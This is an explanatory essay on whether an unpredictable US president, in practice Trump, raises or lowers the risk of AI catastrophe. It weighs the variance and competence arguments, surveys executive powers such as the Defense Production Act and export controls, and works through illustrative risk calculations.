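# Does an unpredictable US president help or hurt AI alignment policy?

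## What a US president can do about AI, and why the question arose

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, especially once the systems become more capable than people. Alignment policy is government action to reduce the risk that misaligned or uncontrolled AI causes a catastrophe. It includes testing models, making companies report on them, limiting their release or training, and negotiating treaties. Most federal alignment policy in the United States has come from the president and executive agencies because Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, so much depends on how a president makes decisions. Since the 2024 election campaign, people worried about an AI catastrophe have argued over whether an unpredictable president, in practice Donald Trump, makes one more or less likely.

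Some of them think unpredictability helps. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, made this case before the election on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, in *AI Under Trump?* (2024). He reasoned that someone who expects disaster from AI probably thinks "things just go bad by default". That person would see no hope in a conventional president, but might hope that one whose actions vary widely would suddenly ban or limit AI when no conventional politician would. This is the variance argument, and Hammond granted that the same variance could bring "very low lows".

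Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, disagreed. He accepted that gambling on Trump makes more sense the worse one thinks the odds are, but he did not think they were that bad, and he believed "competent, stable leadership" could improve them. He thought Trump was much more likely to do serious harm than serious good in a crisis where a single decision might change history. This is the competence argument, that AI risk is lowest under an administration that has capable staff, listens to evidence and follows stable procedures.

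### The danger, and what people want done about it

A system with superhuman abilities could use them to pursue any goal, as Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne explain in *AI Safety*, and some goals might require destroying humanity. Alignment is hard partly because developers train a model on enormous amounts of data, rewarding some outputs and penalizing others, rather than programming its behavior line by line. They then have to run experiments to find out how the model behaves, and it can behave well in every test and still do something else in a situation nobody tried. In this debate, catastrophe risk means the probability of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster caused by AI. Nobody knows how large it is. Labenz put his estimate at 5 to 95 percent, meaning that no one had convinced him the danger was either negligible or inevitable.

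The concern centers on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, notes that this benchmark moves, so today's frontier model will not count as one for long. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead the field in the US. According to the article, the 2026 International AI Safety Report sorts the risks into three groups: misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons; malfunctions, which include misalignment and loss of control; and damage from wide adoption, such as mass job losses. Strictly speaking, alignment belongs under malfunctions. But restrictions made for other reasons also enter the alignment debate, because a government that holds back a model criminals could use for hacking also holds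 back any hidden flaws in that model.

People who take catastrophic AI risk seriously disagree about what to do. Some want development slowed or stopped. On this view, if companies may soon build a superhuman system that nobody knows how to align, tests can confirm the danger but not remove it, and only more time for research would help. The forum post *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* treats a negotiated slowdown by the US and China as quite plausible. Others want testing and disclosure first. Dean Ball, a conservative-leaning technology-policy writer, argued after the 2024 election in Hyperdimensional's *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership* that catastrophic risk was still mostly theoretical, and called for scientific study rather than imminent strict regulation. On that view, a halt gives up real benefits on thin evidence. The two camps would therefore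 judge an erratic president differently. People who want a halt might see a sudden ban as a success, while people who want testing might think it interrupted the work that would show whether a ban made sense.

### Powers that need no vote in Congress

An executive order, a president's written instruction to federal agencies, is the most visible of these powers but rather weak on its own. Bullock (2025) explains in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that an executive order is not a law. A president can use one to announce policy goals and direct officials, but those officials can make a private company do something only if Congress has already given them that power in a statute. An order's power over companies therefore depends on which statute supports it. The next president can also revoke it, as Trump did in 2025 with Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI.

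*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, surveys the legal powers a president might use. It starts with the **Defense Production Act**, which Congress passed during the Korean War so that presidents could steer industry for national defense. Congress has repeatedly widened the definition of "national defense" since. One section of the act lets the government collect information from companies, and the Biden administration apparently relied on it to make developers report on their most powerful models. Another lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. LawAI suggests that a president could, in theory, reserve scarce AI chips for companies that meet safety conditions, or order companies that don't to put other work ahead of dangerous frontier models.

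The allocation power in the Defense Production Act is among the existing powers that come closest to a limit on AI training inside the US, but no president has tried using it that way. It has not been used at all since the end of the Cold War. During the COVID-19 pandemic, officials used a related power to speed up production, not to stop it. The act also lets companies make voluntary agreements with the president's approval, which gives them a defense against antitrust suits. LawAI notes that such an agreement could pause ever-larger training runs or set a pace for them.

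The act's reach is disputed. LawAI found the published objections to Biden's reporting rule "legally dubious", but it also thought an indefinite duty to report was unusual, because earlier surveys under the act had covered an industry at a single point in time. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, doubted that the act lets a president force a company to submit a model for vetting.

**Export controls** are much faster. These are legal limits on sending goods, software or technology abroad or sharing them with foreign nationals, including those inside the United States. The Commerce Department can add an item to a public list. It can also send a single company a private "is informed" letter requiring a license for some activity, a power that Just Security traces to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. These letters skip the usual public comment period. On August 26, 2022, the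 department sent one to the chipmaker Nvidia, requiring a license to export certain chips to China and Russia. In June 2026, it sent one to Anthropic about two of the company's models, a step that Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes as unprecedented.

This power has limits. Export rules generally exclude published software, so they mostly don't apply to a model that anyone can download. Controls on models could also be challenged on free-speech grounds. Courts in the 1990s struck down export rules that barred people from publishing encryption software, and a developer could make the same argument about a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. LawAI thinks the argument is weaker for weights because no human can read them as expression. An essay in the Harvard Law Review questions whether letting someone use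 a model that stays on the company's own servers counts as an export at all.

**Emergency powers** probably give a president less control over AI than they appear to. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a president who declares a national emergency can block transactions that involve foreigners if the threat comes wholly or substantially from abroad. By LawAI's count, it was the sole or main statute in 65 of 71 emergencies since 1976. A president might use it to make US companies pass a safety evaluation before selling AI subscriptions abroad. But Congress exempted "informational materials", and it is unclear whether model weights qualify. A section of the Communications Act of 1934 goes further on paper. It lets the president close or seize certain devices that emit radio-frequency radiation in an emergency, which might arguably include the computers in a data center.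 LawAI found no case of its use and considers it an unlikely tool. Ball and Frazier reject both statutes as a basis for mandatory model review because courts would probably not accept such a broad reading.

**Procurement** gives the president influence over any company that wants federal business. Courts require only a reasonably close connection between a contract condition and economical, efficient purchasing, and LawAI expects that they would uphold an order putting safety conditions into all federal AI contracts. A company could avoid the conditions by giving up its contracts, but the government could limit this by forbidding its contractors to deal with companies that ignore the conditions. The president can also use procurement for purposes other than safety. In 2026, according to Tech Policy Press, the Trump administration sought to bar every federal agency and contractor from using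 Anthropic's model Claude, after a dispute in which the company wanted to keep certain guardrails on its use.

A president can also use **pressure**, which needs no statute, because a company with contracts and export licenses at stake has reasons to agree to a request. The leading companies already voluntarily let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body known until 2025 as the US AI Safety Institute, examine their models. Ball and Frazier proposed building on this with a fixed testing window of two or three weeks before release. The Center for American Progress sees a harsher form of pressure, which it calls "de facto licensing", in OpenAI's decision in June 2026 to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. OpenAI did so at the government's request, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic.

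### What takes a statute or a treaty

All these powers are strongest when a model crosses a border or is involved in a federal contract, and weakest when a US company trains a model at home with its own money. People who want AI development stopped mainly need to stop that training. LawAI considered whether existing law could support a full system for tracking and licensing AI hardware and the creation and release of frontier models, and its short answer was "no".

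Several other parts of AI policy require Congress. As Bullock points out, a president generally cannot override state AI laws by order, though federal lawyers can challenge them in court and agencies can try to withhold grants. New spending also needs an act of Congress, and a testing institute with a large permanent staff would need funding. AI Now Institute's *Reassert Congressional Authority over White House AI Executive Order Overreach* bases the point about spending on the Constitution's Appropriations Clause. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider giving presidents a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Such a statute would also outlast the president who signed it, unless a later Congress repealed it.

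US law alone cannot protect Americans from AI developed abroad. Robert Wright, who writes the newsletter Nonzero, points out that stopping US companies from building AI that helps make biological weapons would not protect Americans from a pathogen designed with another country's AI. He concludes that the US and China have to agree on safeguards and on enough openness to show that both are complying. A president can open such talks and make informal deals alone, but a formal treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate.

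### The 2024 election

The winner of the November 2024 election would hold office until January 2029. For people who expected very powerful AI before then, the election would decide who was in charge when it arrived. Labenz took seriously the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, would arrive by about 2027, and he thought it reasonable to judge the candidates largely on that basis. Ball disliked the term AGI but saw "a reasonably high chance" that Trump would be president when developers reached it.

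The law placed few limits on what the winner of the 2024 election could do about AI. No state or federal safety law yet covered the most powerful models, as Scientific American's *How the Next President Will Determine the Future of AI* (2024) noted, and California's governor had just vetoed a bill that would have set rules for developers in the state. Researchers at Brookings counted 298 AI-related bills in Congress since 2017, 183 introduced after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. None had become a comprehensive law. The Commerce Department was largely responsible for federal policy, but its secretary had said that she was "not a regulator", according to Chatham House's *Harris and Trump's shared goal masks a fundamental AI policy divide* (2024).

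Neither candidate was an obvious choice for voters whose main fear was human extinction from AI. Trump had promised to cancel Biden's AI order on his first day, but had also called AI "maybe the most dangerous thing out there". Kamala Harris had led the US delegation to the first global AI safety summit and announced the US AI Safety Institute there. But in a speech around the same time, she argued that harms to individuals "also feel existential", which some listeners worried about extinction took as a sign that she was focused on other risks. Fortune (2024) called the competing voices around Trump a "wildcard". Observers also disagreed about Elon Musk, who had spent heavily on Trump's campaign. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #44* named him the most prominent AI safety advocate close to Trump, while Chatham House listed him among the backers of Trump's plans to minimize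 AI regulation.

Much of the argument took place on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two websites where people concerned about AI risk had been writing for years. In August 2024 a group of campaign volunteers posted *The case for contributing to the 2024 US election* (2024) on the Effective Altruism Forum, urging readers to give money and time to help Harris win. Hammond and Ball argued for the other side, but for different reasons. Ball's case did not depend on Trump being erratic. He thought Republicans could treat major AI risks as a narrow technical matter, while Democrats tended to attach every other social cause to them. He presented this as an opportunity, not a prediction.

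The election result did not settle the dispute. Al-Sibai (2024) found AI enthusiasts "equal parts stoked and terrified" at the thought of AGI arriving in Trump's second term. In February 2026, Wright still hoped that a president with so little fixed ideology "could wind up doing just about anything", including making a deal with China. *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* has since extended the question to the next election, and recommends that people worried about AI find or persuade candidates by the end of 2027.

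## The argument that erratic action could be good for AI safety

Hammond made an early version of the variance argument in a conversation with Labenz that first aired in August 2024, in Moment of Zen's *Trump, AI, and US-China Relations* (2024). He treated the election as a choice between two gambles. He expected Harris to make incremental changes, which he called the default path, and he doubted that this path was survivable. He pointed to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that astronomers see no sign of other civilizations in a universe that seems to have room for many. One explanation is that civilizations usually destroy themselves.

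Hammond saw some value in an administration that might do something "out of left field". The surprises he described mostly concerned who would be in charge. In a crisis, a president might find the most capable engineer available and give that person full authority. The government might also set up a joint project with the leading AI companies, which he thought would make a pause easier to arrange. Hammond did not suggest that the surprise would be a ban, so the argument that an impulsive president might simply ban dangerous AI is a reconstruction that extends his reasoning.

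### What "unpredictable" can mean

People who call a president unpredictable can mean at least five different things, and some of them would not help the argument at all.

They might mean that the president acts at random, so that no one could predict the next action from the evidence or the politics. For example, a president might halt a training run after sleeping badly, but would have subsidized it after sleeping well. Labenz came close to this reading when he told Hammond on The Cognitive Revolution that Trump was "totally all over the map". Random action offers little hope, because most of the orders a president could give about AI have nothing to do with alignment, and a random one that did would be about as likely to remove a safeguard as to add one.

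The variance argument depends on a single lasting reversal, from promoting AI to restricting it. A president who changes course often is more likely to make that change but also more likely to undo it. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". About a year later, a new frontier model led officials to reconsider, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. The Week's *AI* quotes a journalist who wrote that the administration had "pulled a 180" on oversight. This reversal was probably not random, since the officials seem to have been reacting to what the model could do.

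When policy depends on one person's discretion, outsiders can't tell whose advice that person will take. After the 2024 election, the AI policy consultant Chloe Autio asked in Fortune how things would work out with "so many powerful men with egos" in the room. For most of the second term, the most influential adviser seems to have been David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's AI czar. The Week says that Trump was following Sacks's advice when he repealed Biden's AI safety orders and lifted export controls on AI chips, so another adviser might have led him to a different policy.

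A president can also be unpredictable by ignoring convention. In *The Game Board has been Flipped*, an essay for people who work on AI safety, LintzA (2025) suggested that Trump might be better placed than others to negotiate a binding treaty with China, though he might not want to. The essay compared him to Richard Nixon, whose record as an anticommunist let him open relations with Beijing without looking soft. In 2026, a commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten similarly thought that only a right-wing president could put together an ambitious AI deal that had been proposed. But Nixon could go to China because Americans thought they knew where he stood, so the comparison is a better argument for a reliable hawk than for an erratic president.

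Finally, a leader may keep others guessing on purpose, as a bargaining tactic. Hammond did not believe that Trump had ever meant to leave NATO, but he thought Europe would spend more on defense only if the threat was credible. In the first days of his second term, Trump said he might put tariffs of up to 100 percent on Taiwanese semiconductors, possibly to win concessions from Taiwan or its chipmakers. If he meant to go through with it, he was threatening to make AI chips much more expensive in the same week that he was promoting Stargate, a huge data center project. A bluff works best when the leader never has to act on it, so it would restrict AI only if the other side gave up something that mattered for AI.

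The argument depends mainly on the president's disregard for convention and on personal discretion. The president has to be willing to consider a ban and able to bring one about by deciding to. Randomness doesn't help with either, and bluffing and frequent reversals make it harder to believe that a restriction will last.

### The premises

Written out in full, the argument has five premises.

1. Ordinary policy will not stop dangerous AI. Conventional politicians of either party would do too little, or do it too late.
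2. An erratic president has a real chance of restricting dangerous AI, and a better chance than a conventional president has.
3. Such a restriction would lower catastrophe risk.
4. The restriction would last long enough to matter.
5. The president's harmful surprises do not outweigh the helpful ones.

If all five premises are true, an erratic president makes a catastrophe less likely. Premise 2 no longer sounds far-fetched, because the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026. But the premise compares an erratic president with other presidents, so the restriction doesn't support it if any president would have done the same.

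The second, third and fourth premises must also all hold at once, which is less likely than it may seem. Suppose that an erratic president has a 20 percent chance of restricting AI, that half of such restrictions would lower the risk, and that half of those would last. The chance of a useful restriction is then 5 percent. Suppose also that a useful restriction would cut the risk of catastrophe from 90 percent to 60 percent, a very large effect. On average, the president's good surprises would lower the risk by 1.5 percentage points (5 percent of 30). A 30 percent chance of some other surprise that raised the risk by 5 percentage points would cancel that gain. These numbers are invented, and starting with a 60 percent chance of a restriction would give a more hopeful result. Still, the argument depends heavily on the fifth premise even if the first four are granted.

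### Why pessimists like the gamble more

If all that matters is the probability of survival, variance is not good in itself, even when things look bad. Suppose that probability is 50 percent under a conventional president, and an erratic one is equally likely to raise it to 60 percent or lower it to 40. The average is still 50 percent.

The same point holds in general. Let *r* be the risk under a conventional president, and let *X* be the change, up or down, that an erratic president makes to it. The expected chance of survival under the erratic president is 1 − *r* − E[*X*], where E[*X*] is the average change, so the spread of *X* does not affect it. Someone who wanted spread for its own sake would have to value raising the chance of survival from 50 to 60 percent more than raising it from 40 to 50, and it is hard to see why anyone would.

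For a pessimist, who thinks the default risk is high, a surprise has more room to lower the risk than to raise it. A probability must stay between zero and 100 percent, so a surprise can raise a default risk of *r* by at most 1 − *r* and lower it by at most *r*. If the default risk is 90 percent, the worst surprise adds 10 points and the best removes 90. If it is 10 percent, the worst adds 90 points and the best removes 10. At high default risk, this limit on harm can shift the average change toward lower risk.

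In the most extreme case, every surprise guarantees survival with probability *p* and otherwise guarantees catastrophe. If *r* is the default risk, the gamble lowers the risk when *p* × *r* > (1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*), which simplifies to *p* > 1 − *r*. Someone who puts the default risk at 90 percent should therefore accept the gamble if the good outcome has more than a 10 percent chance, while someone who puts it at 10 percent should require more than a 90 percent chance.

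Real surprises would be much smaller than that, so it is more realistic to treat a surprise as equally likely to double or halve the odds of catastrophe. A 90 percent risk means odds of nine to one. Doubling those odds raises the risk to 94.7 percent, and halving them lowers it to 81.8 percent, for an average of 88.3 percent. The last column of the table repeats this calculation for other starting risks.

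| Risk under a conventional president | Most a bad surprise can add | Most a good surprise can remove | Average risk if the odds are equally likely to double or halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 points | 10 points | 11.7% |
| 50% | 50 points | 50 points | 50% |
| 90% | 10 points | 90 points | 88.3% |

The pessimist gains only 1.7 points, and the optimist loses the same amount. The contrast between 90 points and 10 makes the gamble look far better than this because it compares the largest possible changes in risk rather than the likely ones. For example, a ban that delayed one company by a few months might lower a 90 percent risk to 89 percent.

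Most estimates from researchers are also too low to support this argument. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports odds of 10 or 20 percent, "sometimes far higher". A forum post making the AI-risk case for Harris in 2024 put the risk at 30 percent if she won and 35 percent if Trump did. At any of these figures, a bad surprise could raise the risk by more than a good one could lower it. The reverse is true only for people who think catastrophe is more likely than not.

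Pessimists also have the most reason to care whether a restriction lasts. The calculation so far is for a danger that people face once. If a 90 percent risk instead returned with every presidential term, the chance of surviving two terms would be 1 percent. A restriction that cut the risk to 60 percent in the first term and then lapsed would raise that chance to only 4 percent.

The starting figure may also be the wrong baseline. A friend once advised Labenz to worry less about estimating the odds than about how far people could change them. The gamble has to beat the best available alternative, which may be better than doing nothing. If a competent government could cut a 90 percent risk to 70 percent, an erratic president would have to get it below 70. Hammond would presumably answer that no such government was on the ballot. That is also Premise 1, and much of the disagreement is about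 whether it is true.

### Why a surprise might take the form of a restriction

The arithmetic cannot show that an erratic president would restrict AI rather than, say, subsidize it. That requires a claim about politics, which people have made in several ways.

Hammond's argument was about the Republican coalition. Around the time of the conversation, he published an essay making an effective altruist case for Trump. In it he granted that the typical Republican lawmaker was much more a technology optimist than a doomsayer, but he thought Republican hostility to Big Tech could set off a backlash at any moment. Libertarians feared AI surveillance and censorship, populists feared that AI would undermine what it means to be human, and some evangelical Christians associated it with the end times. On the podcast he added that the broadcaster Tucker Carlson had called for bombing data centers.

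A backlash of this kind would come from grievances that anyone could study in advance, and the president would suddenly give in to them. It might also target the wrong problem. People who are angry about censorship want rules on what chatbots and social networks may suppress, and such rules do nothing about a model that escapes human control. Hammond worried that professionals whose jobs were at risk would push Democrats to slow down the use of AI without making it safer, and the same could happen with a Republican backlash.

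Hammond also had a theory of why Republicans might act on a mostly theoretical danger. He based it on *Asymmetric Politics*, by the political scientists Matt Grossmann and David Hopkins, who describe the Democratic Party as a coalition of social groups and the Republican Party as the vehicle of an ideological movement. No interest group suffers from a catastrophe that has not happened yet, so Hammond expected a party of interest groups to neglect it. His main evidence was Operation Warp Speed, the first Trump administration's program to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. No lobby had asked for it, and he credited free-market economists in the administration with doing the preparatory work. By his account, the program brought the vaccines forward by five or six months and saved up to 200,000 lives.

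Labenz was glad of Warp Speed but thought that Hillary Clinton might well have managed something similar. Warp Speed is also a strange precedent for a ban, because it removed obstacles to a technology that companies wanted to sell, whereas a restriction on frontier AI would obstruct some of the richest companies in the world. And much of Hammond's case had little to do with erratic behavior. He had volunteered on a policy committee for Project 2025, a conservative plan for the next administration, and was surprised by how many people from the AI safety field he met there. He expected a second Trump term to be better staffed and less divided than the first, but Labenz did not believe it.

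One commenter on the forum post that supported Harris argued more generally that slowing down AI would be slightly easier if the US became more autocratic, because fewer people would need to be convinced. As an example, the commenter said that US lawmakers have always been too afraid of angering drivers to tax gasoline as heavily as European governments do, and that a less democratic country would have done more about climate change. The commenter expected voters to be just as protective of AI once they found it useful.

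This argument relies on personal discretion, not erratic behavior, so it would also apply to a steady autocrat. Nor did it favor Trump, since the commenter thought that elites were easier to persuade than the public and that a Harris victory would strengthen elites slightly more than a Trump victory would. The argument's weakness is that companies that want the restriction lifted would also have only one person to convince, and they have far more money than safety advocates to spend on access.

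Another reader suggested that developers might solve part of the alignment problem and build a very powerful AI that does whatever its operator intends, including cruel things. In the hands of an authoritarian state, such a system might cause suffering on an enormous scale. The commenter replied that this seemed a lot less likely than extinction. That may be right, but the possibility undermines the pessimist's calculation, which treats extinction as the worst possible outcome. If some outcomes are worse, a person who puts the risk of extinction at 90 percent still has a great deal to lose.

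Wright's version, published in NonZero Newsletter in February 2026, has the least to do with chance. He asked whether Trump, despite destabilizing so much else, could end up steadying the AI transition, and concluded that this was possible under three conditions. The first was that AI can be governed only through an understanding between the US and China. The second was that Trump has few fixed convictions and cares a great deal about his approval rating. As evidence, Wright cited an immigration crackdown in Minneapolis, which Trump defended until it proved unpopular and the administration began to wind it down. The third was that AI would cause a calamity frightening enough to change public opinion without killing huge numbers of people.

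Wright thought that after such a scare, Trump would listen to anyone with a plan that would calm people down and earn Trump a place in history. A second-term president would not need the technology industry's campaign money again, and many of his supporters already distrusted AI. Trump also did not share Biden's view of relations with China as a struggle between democracy and autocracy, which Wright blamed for much of Biden's difficulty with Beijing.

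The president in this scenario is not very erratic. He follows public opinion, so anyone who could foresee the scare could foresee his response. But conventional politicians follow public opinion too, and after an AI disaster alarming enough to move Trump, a conventional president would probably also want restrictions. The advantage that premise 2 requires would therefore shrink in the situation where a restriction is most likely. That leaves Wright's claim that Trump could deal with China more easily, but one of Wright's readers doubted China would have much faith that any position Trump took would last.

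### The surprises nobody wants

Wright called his scenario hopeful. Premise 5 requires comparing it with the bad scenarios the same president might produce, which he did not do.

The discretion that lets a president make helpful surprise decisions also makes harmful ones more likely. Scott Alexander's blog post *ACX Endorses Harris, Oliver, Or Stein*, published on Astral Codex Ten before the 2024 election, describes the mechanism, though it is not about AI. Alexander's model was Hugo Chávez, the former president of Venezuela, who replaced competent and independent officials with people who would not contradict him. Not all of his ideas were bad, but nobody was left to veto the ones that were. Alexander did not expect Trump to go that far, and worried more that each president who broke the rules would make it easier for the next. A president who did not have to persuade anyone could ban a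 dangerous model, but could also order a company to finish it.

People disagree about which surprises are good. Hammond mentioned a leaked draft order that called for "Manhattan Projects" on AI and for broad deregulation, and he took it as a sign that people around Trump understood what was coming. Labenz found the comparison chilling because the original Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb, and he did not want a second arms race. He suspected that Trump might calm small conflicts while creating the conditions for a very large one. If so, years without a disaster would be poor evidence that his unpredictability was helping.

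To someone pessimistic enough, nearly any disruption looks helpful. One reader of the pro-Harris post asked whether a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would reduce AI risk by destroying the main source of advanced chips. The commenter who wanted fewer people to persuade thought humanity would have much better odds with a fifth or a tenth of the world's material resources. Both ideas follow from the premise that the default path almost certainly ends in extinction. By that reasoning, a war or a depression might help as much as an erratic president. Someone who accepts the argument about presidents but recoils from the one about Taiwan may be less sure of the 90 percent than they thought.

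Labenz agreed that reforming the government probably takes a leader with an independent power base, and he said he was inclined to gamble at some point. But he wanted to "fold this hand" and wait for a candidate he could trust. Waiting makes sense if there will be another presidential election before the most dangerous systems arrive, but on the 2027 timeline that Labenz took seriously, the systems would arrive first.

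## The case for a competent administration

Nobody can predict every decision a president would face if very powerful AI arrived during their term. Supporters of the competence argument therefore care less about what candidates say about AI than about how they would respond to new evidence. *AI Risk and the US Presidential Candidates* (2024), a LessWrong post from that January, predicts that superintelligent AI will cause human extinction unless someone prevents it, and ranks the candidates by what they had said and done about AI. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had said on a podcast that AI "could kill us all", came first. In the comments, one reader asked whether his stance on vaccines should count against him. Another thought judgment mattered more than agreement about the danger, since a lot of evidence about AI would probably arrive during the next president's term.

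### Comparing the candidates trait by trait

Alex Lintz, one of the campaign volunteers behind *The case for contributing to the 2024 US election*, made this argument in the most detail. In September 2024 Lintz posted a revised version on LessWrong, *Why the 2024 election matters, the AI risk case for Harris*, which compared the candidates on traits that would matter if AGI arrived soon. The volunteers were openly trying to elect Harris, and Lintz warned that the attempt at objectivity was "surely far from perfect".

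| Trait | Advantage | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Appreciation of AI risk | Unclear | Harris stressed present harms, and Trump would probably adopt his backers' views |
| Willingness to hear advisers worried about AI | Harris, moderate | She would inherit Biden's fairly good relations with the safety community |
| General competence | Harris, moderate | She had more talent to draw on, despite high turnover among her own staff |
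| Caution | Harris, moderate | Trump tended to take risks with little thought |
| Willingness to act outside the range of accepted policy | Trump, moderate | He had done so repeatedly, and Harris apparently had not |
| Ability to recognize good arguments | Harris, strong | Many of Trump's former advisers thought poorly of his reasoning |
| Respect for democratic norms | Harris, strong | Trump tried to overturn the 2020 election |
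| Limited appetite for power | Harris, strong | Former aides described Trump as preoccupied with keeping power |
| Ability to carry out projects | Trump, moderate | He had Operation Warp Speed to his credit, and Harris had led no major project |

Lintz also gave Harris slight advantages in adapting to new circumstances and in international negotiation, and gave Trump a slight advantage in not burdening companies needlessly.

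Trump's two moderate advantages resemble the variance argument. Lintz thought making AI go well might require steps no ordinary politician would consider, and that another administration might have let red tape slow Warp Speed. After the election, Lintz took this further in the essay comparing Trump to Nixon. The advantage in carrying out projects was less clear, because courts and officials had stopped several of Trump's first-term initiatives.

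In the comparison, the 2020 strike that killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani counts against Trump on caution, because he apparently ordered it with almost no deliberation, and in his favor on willingness to act outside accepted policy. The attempt to overturn the election also counts both ways. Someone who breaks with convention easily will do it for bad reasons as well as good ones, so adding up the ratings would be misleading.

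Lintz granted that Trump could "swing hard" toward concern about AI safety and called Trump's position "higher variance", but doubted that Trump would act sensibly even if someone convinced him. Lintz also conceded that Trump might be the better choice if the next president had to do something highly unusual and risky in a hurry. Still, Lintz considered Trump's drive for power, disregard for democratic institutions and general lack of competence "essentially disqualifying".

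One reader asked what democratic norms had to do with extinction. Lintz replied that the president might be in charge of deploying AGI and negotiating with other countries about it, so that person's values would matter enormously. Lintz thought contempt for democracy suggested a lack of values and a hunger for power, which would be dangerous in someone directing such a powerful technology. Lintz was less sure that a president who respects public opinion would regulate AI because the public wants regulation.

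### What the estimates imply

Lintz then put numbers on the comparison, calling them "extremely rough and made up". Lintz assumed a 25 percent chance that AGI arrives before 2032. If it does, the assumed chance of an existential catastrophe before that year is 30 percent if Harris wins and 35 percent if Trump wins. Multiplying gives a total risk of 7.5 percent under Harris and 8.75 percent under Trump, a difference of 1.25 percentage points.

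Lintz wanted to work out what a campaign donation was worth. In Lintz's model, $10 million in well-chosen donations had a 0.16 percent chance of changing the election result. Multiplying that by the estimated 1.25-point reduction in risk from a Harris victory, the donations would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe before 2032 by about 1 in 50,000. Lintz doubled the benefit of a Harris victory to allow for other dangers, such as nuclear war and AI risk after 2032.

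The same figures can be used to calculate how likely a restriction would have to be for Trump to match Harris. Suppose AGI arrives before 2032. Let *q* be the chance that Trump imposes a lasting restriction, and let *s* be the risk, in percent, once it is in place. The average risk under Trump is then 35 − *q* × (35 − *s*), which equals Harris's 30 percent when *q* = 5 / (35 − *s*). A restriction that cut the risk to 20 percent would need a one in three chance of happening, and one that cut it to 10 percent would need a one in five chance.

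These figures rise if Trump might also do something harmful. Suppose there is a one in four chance that he raises the risk from 35 to 45 percent, and that he would not impose the restriction in that case. This adds 2.5 points to the average risk, so the restriction has to lower it by 7.5 points instead of 5. The restriction would need a 50 percent chance of happening if it cut the risk to 20 percent, or a 30 percent chance if it cut the risk to 10 percent.

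Lintz's 35 percent may already include some chance of a restriction, since Lintz considers the possibility that Trump would change his mind. In that case, the risk under Trump without a restriction must be higher than 35 percent. If the estimate included a 10 percent chance of a restriction that cut the risk to 20 percent, the risk without it would be 36.7 percent, and the restriction would need a 40 percent chance to bring the average down to Harris's 30 percent. The table gives the results for both sizes of restriction. All the numbers behind the table are illustrative except the 30 and 35 percent.

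| Risk after a lasting restriction | Chance it needs | Chance it needs with a harmful surprise added | Chance it needs if the 35% already includes a 10% chance of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 50% | 40% |
| 10% | 20% | 30% | 28% |

A one in five chance of a restriction is enough only if the restriction would remove most of the danger and stay in force until 2032, almost three years after Trump leaves office. A brief ban, or one that left most of the danger in place, would have to be much more likely.

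The result also depends heavily on the first two guesses. One reader found them "very shaky" and said their own intuition might be 20 percent under Harris and 50 percent under Trump, or just as easily the reverse. If the risk were 20 percent under Harris and 50 percent under Trump, a restriction that cut Trump's risk to 20 percent would have to be certain for his risk to match Harris's. With the figures reversed, Trump's risk would be lower even without a restriction.

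In a March 2024 survey, when Biden was still the candidate, 26 experts on AI safety and governance estimated how much better the future would be in expectation if he beat Trump. The average answer was 25 percent better and the median was 9 percent, so a few respondents probably saw a much larger difference than the rest. The results suggest that specialists tended to agree with Lintz about which candidate was safer, but the sample was small and politics may have affected the answers. Hammond argued in *The EA case for Trump 2024* that effective altruists expected more from Democrats on AI partly because most were Democrats themselves.

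### How competence would lower the risk

A president's judgment affects AI risk largely through other people, because the president will not personally test a model or write an export rule. Someone in government has to be able to tell whether a company's safety tests are any good, or whether a warning sign is serious. A commenter on the January 2024 post pointed out that most of the knowledge needed to make policy is outside the White House, among regulators, national security staff and lobbyists. Another expected Project 2025 to make it harder to hire qualified civil servants. Lintz worried about Schedule F, a proposed order that would let Trump dismiss up to 50,000 officials.

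When staff stay, the government also keeps what they have learned. An evaluator who has tested three generations of models knows which tests the last one beat and which of the company's assurances proved wrong. Lintz expected Harris to keep many of Biden's people, so this knowledge would have carried over.

Officials also need information that only the companies have. Because testing is voluntary, a company will probably share more with officials it knows and trusts to keep its secrets. It has reason to share as little as possible if those officials keep changing, or if it fears the White House will use its disclosures against it.

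None of this helps if the president won't listen. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander warned about leaders who remove their critics, though he was writing about government in general, not AI. Chávez lost anyone who could veto his bad ideas. He also often put his ego or his short-term hold on power ahead of the country, and no system punished him for it. Alexander saw the beginnings of this in the Republican Party, where Trump had spent eight years getting rid of people willing to stand up to him. He found the Democrats' infighting less worrying, because a disorganized party has trouble concentrating power.

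A president needs critics when restricting AI as well as when deregulating it. If a president wants to ban a dangerous model overnight, somebody has to point out that the draft order misses a more capable model from another company, or that it would also cut off the researchers looking for the model's flaw. The ban will be worse if the president has fired everyone willing to point out such problems.

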